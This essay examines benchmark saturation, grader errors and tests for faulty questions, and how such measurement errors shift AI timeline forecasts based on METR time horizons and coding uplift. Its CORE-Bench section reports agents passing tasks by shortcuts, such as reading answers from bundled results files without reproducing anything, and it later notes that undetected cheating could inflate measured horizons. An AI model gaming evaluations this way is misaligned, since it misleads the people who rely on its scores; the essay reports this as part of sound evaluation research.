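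Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20. But they were also almost two years older on average, so the problems may not be the cause.

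The index can't identify the cause of a plateau because it uses only two scores and the number of questions. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although the best models score only about 79% on it. The same questions may be too hard for all of these models, or the grader may reject many correct answers. Song and Park make the same objection to measures based on leaderboards.

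### Five tests

The table shows what researchers should expect from five tests that can separate the two explanations.

| Test | If the grader limits the scores | If the systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts re-mark the rejected answers | Many are correct, or the question has no right answer | Most are wrong |
| Compare rejected answers from strong, unrelated models | The models often agree on one answer | Their answers usually differ |
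| Compare strong and weak models on each question | Strong models fail some questions more often than weak ones do | Strong models do at least as well on nearly every question |
| Regrade the same answers with a better grader | Scores rise | Scores barely change |
| Give the same models harder, well-graded questions | Newer models do better than older ones | Newer models do no better |

A benchmark can have both problems at once, so the results will often be mixed.

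### Re-marking the failures

Experts get the rejected answers mixed with accepted answers and answers from the key, without being told which is which. For each question, they decide whether it has a right answer and whether the answer they were given is right. Hiding the source helps keep experts from defending an answer because it is in the key, or from deferring to a leading model that disagrees with the key.

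Suppose the best system is stuck at 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Experts re-mark the 80 rejected answers and find that 55 belong to faulty questions and 25 are real mistakes. If the 920 accepted answers are all correct, the system got 920 of the 945 sound questions right, or about 97%. Its benchmark score can rise by at most 2.5 points unless it passes some of the faulty questions.

The same re-marking can also reveal progress that is hard to see in the raw scores. If the previous system scored 91% and failed the same 55 faulty questions, it made 35 real mistakes. The new system made 25, which is 29% fewer, although its score rose by only one percentage point.

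If experts re-mark only the failures, they miss wrong answers that the grader accepted, so they should check some accepted answers too. If they check 100 of the 920 and find three wrong, about 28 of the 920 are probably wrong, and the true success rate is about 94%. This more than doubles the estimated failure rate on sound questions, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Because the sample is small, three errors in 100 are consistent with anything from 6 to 78 wrong answers among the 920, or a true success rate from 89% to 97%.

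This test is expensive, and experts make mistakes too. If they misjudge eight of the 80 rejected answers in the same direction, they will count 17 or 33 real mistakes instead of 25. The hardest questions may have answers that the experts can't judge at all.

### Agreement against the key

It takes less work to start with questions on which strong models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the key. Such agreement is a reason to suspect the key. If five models all got a four-option question wrong, and each picked one of the three wrong options at random, all five would pick the same one only once in 81 cases.

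However, the cause may be a tempting wrong option, as on GPQA Diamond. If each of five models that get a question wrong has an 80% chance of choosing that option, all five will choose it about a third of the time. Models can also share misconceptions, especially if they learned from the same texts or from each other's outputs.

Song and Park replace all the wrong options with unrelated city names to make them less tempting. The right answer should then be obvious, so they send any question that models still get wrong to human reviewers. They warn that some of these failures come from the replacement itself rather than from a bad question.

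The method can also miss a wrong key if the keyed answer is on topic. Suppose the key gives "oxygen" as the gas that plants absorb for photosynthesis. A model that has to choose between oxygen, Paris, Lima and Oslo will probably choose oxygen, so nobody will notice the error.

### Questions that stronger models fail

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions on which better models do worse. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, they prove, then the probability of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

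***p* = σ(*θ* − *z*)**

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *z* is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function used for time horizons. Under this formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so success on one question should correlate positively with success on any other and with the total score. Truong and colleagues compute three statistics based on these correlations and send the questions with unusually low or negative values to experts. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

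Suppose, for example, that a four-option question has a wrong answer key. Weak models that guess will match the key about 25% of the time, while strong models that know the right answer will almost never match it. If the question is sound but very hard, strong models should do at least as well as guessing.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems in which an earlier audit had judged 88 of 997 questions invalid. Their statistics found these questions with less checking than two simpler methods, one of which selects the questions on which models' results vary most. But each statistic missed some of the invalid questions. At best, 84% of the questions the method flagged were faulty, compared with about 9% of GSM8K questions picked at random.

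The method can flag sound questions if a benchmark tests several skills. For example, a few law questions in a benchmark that is mostly mathematics could have negative correlations if the models that are best at mathematics are weak at law. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the value of their statistics depends on whether one overall ability fairly describes performance on the benchmark. The method would also flag a sound question with a trap that only strong models fall into.

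This test has a more serious weakness near a grader's ceiling. If every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. This happens when a question has no answer, or when it is open-ended and has a wrong key that nobody would match by chance. Such questions lower the ceiling for every system, but the test can't detect them, so a benchmark can pass and still have a low ceiling.

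### Regrading the same answers

Researchers who have kept the models' answers can grade them again with a better grader. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the grading. The Yale physicists' audit of PHYBench relied mainly on this method.

But scores also rise if the new grader is simply more lenient. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and scores 83.9% with the old grader, which accepts 93% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. A grader that accepts 99% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones would give it 89.3%. A much worse grader that accepts 93% of correct answers and 56% of wrong ones would also give it 89.3%.

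Researchers can tell these cases apart only if experts mark a sample of the answers, so that they can measure how often each grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. This is especially important when the new grader is a judge model, since judge models often accept wrong answers. Regrading doesn't help with questions that have no right answer.

### Harder questions of the same kind

Researchers can also test the same models on harder questions that they can grade reliably. If three successive models all score about 92% on the old benchmark but 30%, 45% and 60% on the harder one, the old benchmark failed to show their progress. If the models score 40%, 41% and 39% on the harder one, they have probably stopped improving at this kind of task.

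The new questions should require the same skill as the old ones, which is hard to guarantee. A harder mathematics test might require longer calculations instead of better reasoning. Hard questions are also more likely to have wrong answer keys. The test can't show any improvement unless the models solve some of the new questions.

### CORE-Bench

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) examined CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that agents had nearly mastered. Each of its 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data from a published research paper. The agent has to get the code running and then answer questions about the results. According to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's makers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new harness and they corrected a few grading errors by hand.

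Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the agents' logs for problems, then read every failure and every flagged run themselves. They included successes in the review to find undeserved passes. The review was not blind, because they looked for different problems depending on how the grader had marked a run.

They found errors in 15 tasks:

- In seven, the grader rejected valid answers. For example, one result appeared rounded in a figure and unrounded in a text file, and the grader accepted only the rounded version.
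- Four were unsolvable, for instance because they needed a dataset from a dead link.
- Three had unclear or faulty questions.
- One had a wrong key, which gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest.

In 20 tasks, including four of the 15, an agent could take a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code, without reproducing anything. This meant 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one fault. The errors made scores too low and the shortcuts made them too high, so correcting only the errors would have given a misleading result.

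Weaker agents had not revealed most of these faults. They often got stuck on incompatible software versions, long before they could find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader rejected. The same faulty tasks can therefore have little effect on the early part of a trend and a large effect on the later part.

The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. On the resulting 39-task benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, the best agent solved every task and several others missed only one. Shortcuts alone therefore do not explain the high scores on the original.

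The results also give an estimate of the new grader's ceiling. GPT-5.4 solved each of the 39 tasks with at least one harness, so the ceiling should be 100% unless some of those passes were undeserved. Anyone with results for individual questions can make the same estimate for other benchmarks by calculating the share of questions that at least one system has passed honestly. The true ceiling is at least that high.

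A poor harness can also hold scores down. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, a harness built for this benchmark, and 95% with OpenAI's Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. Someone testing it only with CORE-Agent might have concluded that the model could do about half of this work. Regrading its answers would not have corrected that conclusion, because many of the failures were real mistakes that the model avoided with a better harness.

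The researchers also built CORE-Bench OOD, a set of 19 tasks mostly from physics and engineering, which the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84% and 100% on it, so the agents' success was not limited to the original fields. But the new tasks were not designed to be harder, so they can't show how much more the agents could do.

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the top five agents on the new set are statistically indistinguishable. They use Akhtar and colleagues' criterion, which counts two scores as different only if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. With only 19 tasks, this criterion is extremely weak at separating agents. An agent that solved 11 tasks would count as indistinguishable from one that solved all 19, although an ordinary significance test would clearly separate them. The agents' high scores are better evidence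 that they can do these tasks than the lack of a measurable difference between them is.

### The original ARC-AGI

Scores on the original ARC-AGI, published in 2019, plateaued because of limits in the systems being tested. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program accepts an answer only if every square is right.

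People could solve these tasks, but for years language models did badly on them. The grader was probably not the cause, because it checked for an exact answer, and people's success showed that the examples usually contained enough information to find it. Regrading the models' failures would have changed little, except on tasks where more than one rule fitted the examples.

Akhtar and colleagues, in the slides for their ICML talk, cite this benchmark as an example of stagnation, a plateau below the ceiling, that ended after a breakthrough in how models work. Scores rose sharply once developers built reasoning models, and in July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. Since the grader can give a score that high, it could not have been what kept the earlier models' scores so low.

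## How measurement errors reach AI timeline forecasts

A forecaster who extends a measured trend also extends its errors. How far an error moves the forecast date depends on whether it shifts the whole trend line, tilts it or bends it.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

Suppose every measured time horizon is too long by a factor of *k*. The trend line keeps its slope, and the true horizon reaches any given length later than forecast by

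**delay = *D* log₂ *k***

where *D* is the doubling time. Horizons that are twice too long cost one doubling time, and horizons that are ten times too long cost 3.3. The delay is the same whether the milestone is one year away or ten.

An error in the doubling time makes the forecast date more wrong with every doubling. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. It shows how many months the horizon would take to reach three longer task lengths, using METR's doubling times since 2024 (89 days), since 2023 (131 days) and since 2019 (196 days).

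| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 | 16 | 24 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 | 32 | 48 |

A twofold error in the measured level would add three, four or six months to every figure in a column, depending on the column. The choice of column changes the figure for a working month by 13 months and the figure for a working year by more than two years.

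Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the long-run slope and the date when the horizon reaches a working month mattered most. He put that date at 2030. The table gives early 2028 even at the long-run slope, because it starts from Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon is well above the long-run line. A single model is a weak starting point, though. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which covers 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the fastest rate.

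An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the measured trend as well as its level. If the recorded length is proportional to the true length raised to a power *γ*, the measured doubling time is the true one divided by *γ*. Suppose METR's lengths are right for one-minute tasks and twice too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Then *γ* would be about 1.10, so a measured doubling time of 89 days would correspond to a true one of 98 days, and Opus 4.6's true horizon would be about 6.6 hours. The horizon would reach one working month after 15 months instead of 11.

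If horizons keep growing exponentially, a tenfold error in their measured level adds between 10 and 21 months to the forecast of when they will reach a working month. Even with an error that large, the forecast can still be that they will get there within a few years, but it can't specify the year.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimate how much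 effective compute would produce it, and simulate when a company will have that much.

They see two large weaknesses in this method. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR's tasks can't settle this because they are self-contained and involve no interaction with a person, while most months-long jobs require collaboration. Kwa points out that there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback.

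The other weakness is the assumption that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Kwa finds the basic argument good. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, so at some point the doublings must speed up. But forecasters have little data on how quickly they will. If the next doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

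**total time = *T*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)**

When *r* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of only *T*/(1 − *r*), which is 40 months for *T* = 4 months and *r* = 0.9. The next table applies the formula to the 10.7 doublings between Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 71 minutes and a working year. For simplicity, it uses calendar time, whereas the AI Futures model uses effective compute.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a working year | Date reached |
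|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9) | 27 | May 2028 |
| the same time (*r* = 1) | 43 | September 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last (*r* = 1.1) | 71 | January 2032 |

In the AI Futures model, according to Kwa, changing the corresponding parameter alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

Errors in task lengths can look like this kind of speed-up. Suppose the horizon really doubles every four months, but the recorded lengths of the tasks that determine it are twice as inflated in the second year as in the first. The horizon will seem to double three times in the first year and four times in the second. A forecaster who expects this pattern to continue will estimate that each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last, and that the next 10.7 doublings will take a year and a half. They will actually take more than three and a half years, plus another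 four months because the true horizon is only half the measured one. If the lengths had been inflated twofold in both years, the forecast would have been off by only those four months.

### The April 2026 update

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

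- They switched to METR's revised task suite.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), partly because the trend was faster on the new suite and partly because new models had continued it.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

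The update doesn't give the contribution of each change, but it can be estimated roughly by assuming that every doubling takes the same time. Going from 5.5 months per doubling to 4 shortens the 10.7 doublings needed to reach a working year by 16 months. Lowering the requirement removes another 1.6 doublings, which would have taken almost nine months at the old rate. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than the 25-month total, probably because his model already included faster later doublings.

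The new suite alone had shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, which accounts for most of the forecasters' revision. Over 10.7 doublings, the difference amounts to about a year, and it came from changing the tasks, not from any change in the models. The new suite may well be more accurate, in which case the old forecast was too late. Kokotajlo's lower requirement, however, was a judgement about one impressive model, and no revision of METR's data could confirm or refute it.

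### Coding uplift

By August the group had added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. They prefer uplift because they are less uncertain about which uplift value corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because the forecast depends less on how much faster than exponential the growth is.

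Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and *D* the doubling time, the wait is

**time = *D* log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median values are *U* = 2, *U*\* = 20 and *D* = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

Estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With *U* = 1.04 the formula gives early 2030, and with *U* = 4 it gives September 2027.

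The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's employee surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues think employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. They are right if employees always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, because a constant factor doesn't change the growth rate. But the early figure was so close to 1 that a small error in it would noticeably change the doubling time. Assuming the later figure is right, a true starting uplift of 1.5 would give a doubling time of 2.7 months, and 1.1 would give 1.4 months.

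The forecast still depends on benchmarks even though it uses uplift. The forecasters lengthened the two-month figure to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A grader that distorts the index therefore also distorts this adjustment.

Later self-reports differ even more. In informal polls and interviews that METR collected at Anthropic, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and *Research acceleration* reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of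 about 1.7. The formula above gives an Automated Coder in four months for an uplift of 12 and in two years for 1.7. The companies have different models, and research productivity isn't the same as coding speed, but part of the sevenfold difference in uplift probably comes from the difference in questions.

### Revenue and other substitutes

Forecasters can use revenue to measure AI progress without a grader, because customers decide what an AI system is worth to them, even for work that no program can check. But revenue rises with advertising, lower prices and new data centers as well as with better models, and customers may overlook the same faults in long reports that expert raters do. Forecasters must also decide how much revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

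Lifland and colleagues were surprised that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar median dates, and found this "somewhat encouraging". But the dates are still very uncertain. In August, Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on one after October 2070.

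Whether AI has progressed faster or slower than forecast has also depended on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared reality with *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of very rapid progress. They judged that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The first comparison would already have given 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was only 17% of the predicted value. The reply was that the companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

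Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to judge the model's output. But base models have not had the later training that teaches them to work as agents, and that training has driven much of the recent progress in programming. Converting perplexity into a date for an Automated Coder would again require tasks with graders.

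### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question needs an outcome that outsiders can check, and a published measurement provides one. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters about METR's 80% horizon, and some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolve on benchmark scores. To answer such questions, forecasters have to predict the errors in the measurement as well as how capable the systems will be.

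How much grading errors matter depends on the success rate that the forecasting question requires. The table assumes a system with a true 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of *β* = 0.6, and a grader that accepts 93% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The measured horizon is the task length at which the observed success rate equals the required rate.

| Required success rate | True horizon | Measured horizon |
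|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | none |

The grader's errors halve the measured 80% time horizon, so a forecast question about that horizon resolves yes one doubling time later. Even a perfect system could not pass a 95% threshold with this grader.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. His complaint is fair, but METR's suite can't provide those data. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks kept every score at or below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

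Kwa notes that METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. A forecasting question about that horizon could therefore resolve against a model because it did better on very long tasks.

A forecasting question that resolves on METR's published measurements also depends on METR publishing them in time. METR warns that it may not measure a new model for some time, or at all. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a threshold by the end of the year and, if one does, a 75% chance that METR will report it in time. The right forecast for the question is about 53%, and a reader who takes this as the chance that such a model will exist underestimates that chance.

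When a measure reaches its limit, a forecasting question about it can become unanswerable. METR's January suite can't reliably measure a 40-hour horizon, so a question about one needs a newer suite. The choice of suite can decide the result. GPT-5, for example, was below a three-hour threshold on METR's first suite and above it on the second. If evaluators abandon a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a question can resolve as "no" only because nobody reports scores any more. Question writers can prevent some of these problems by naming the version, a substitute measure and the conditions for cancelling the question. Choosing a threshold well inside the test's range is even safer.

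### Has progress sped up since 2024?

METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its long-run figure. If the difference is real, forecasters should use the faster rate, and perhaps expect further acceleration.

The measured time horizons alone don't show how growth will continue. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, compared steady exponential growth with two faster kinds of growth and with growth that levels off. All four curves fitted about equally well, even after adding older models back to 2019, but their predictions differed greatly. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month.

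Growth may have sped up recently. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every 190 days between the first two models and about every 102 days between the last two. Lee says it is unclear whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artifact.

METR's Tom Cunningham worried that estimates of the longest tasks' lengths might be biased, which could have exaggerated the acceleration. Lee's figures would show no acceleration if Opus 4.6's horizon were about 3.2 hours. For that to be the true horizon, the lengths of the tasks that determined it would have to be overstated almost fourfold relative to those that determined o1's. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, still gives a doubling time of about 142 days, so a twofold bias would reduce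 the acceleration but not eliminate it. This comparison uses only three models, and cheating that METR failed to detect could have inflated the latest horizon.

Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. This makes the acceleration look larger, because most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 happened in that range, where a longer horizon takes little extra ability. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of its four measures, but those three lean towards programming and mathematics.

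Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but argues that progress on work inside AI companies is not keeping pace. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If the 33- to 41-fold gap he finds between index-based horizons and horizons on such work stayed constant, forecasts would have the level wrong by about five doublings, or 20 to 21 months at four months per doubling. If the gap is growing, as he argues, the forecasts also have the wrong slope.

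OpenAI's published figures suggest that the answer depends on the success rate one requires. A logistic curve through each month's success rates on assignments of two to four hours and four to eight hours gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter, so the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are extrapolations to assignments much shorter than two hours, but the October value matches the one Naam gives after his adjustments. Both real unreliability and ambiguous assignments that no agent can complete would flatten the curve. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running models, so delegating more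 monitoring would raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a smaller gap than Naam. It estimates that 50% horizons are two or three times shorter on random tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly. It also estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Moving from these tasks to the internal ones can therefore shorten the horizon about 60-fold, which is nearly six doublings, or about two years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

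### The forecasts of November 2026

In November, METR reported that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which led forecasters to rely on the change in slope. A constant error cancels out of that ratio. If every index point overstated progress by half, both slopes would be too steep by the same proportion. Only an error that changed around October 2025 could produce a false acceleration, for instance if Anthropic began to train much more heavily on the kinds of task in the index. Old benchmarks close to their ceilings would instead hide some of the acceleration.

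Outsiders can check little of this. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure. She adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

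Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, which matches counting 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

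Their methods give these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

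Most of these methods depend on index scores, self-reports or automation figures from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they appear. The first method is particularly sensitive to the 1.7 figure, which determines which simulated futures count. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, its contribution could be between a factor of 1.24 and 2.6.

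If AI caused the acceleration, better models should speed up progress further, but if inputs such as spending were the main cause, progress could slow when spending does. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

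In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50% and asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. Assuming no further acceleration, a milestone three years away at the old pace would take 2.3 years at 1.3 times that pace, which is METR's lower figure, 1.6 years at 1.9 times and one year at 3 times. Most of that range is consistent with a forecast of much faster progress than before 2025, but a forecast for 2027 requires the higher figures or a milestone that is already close.
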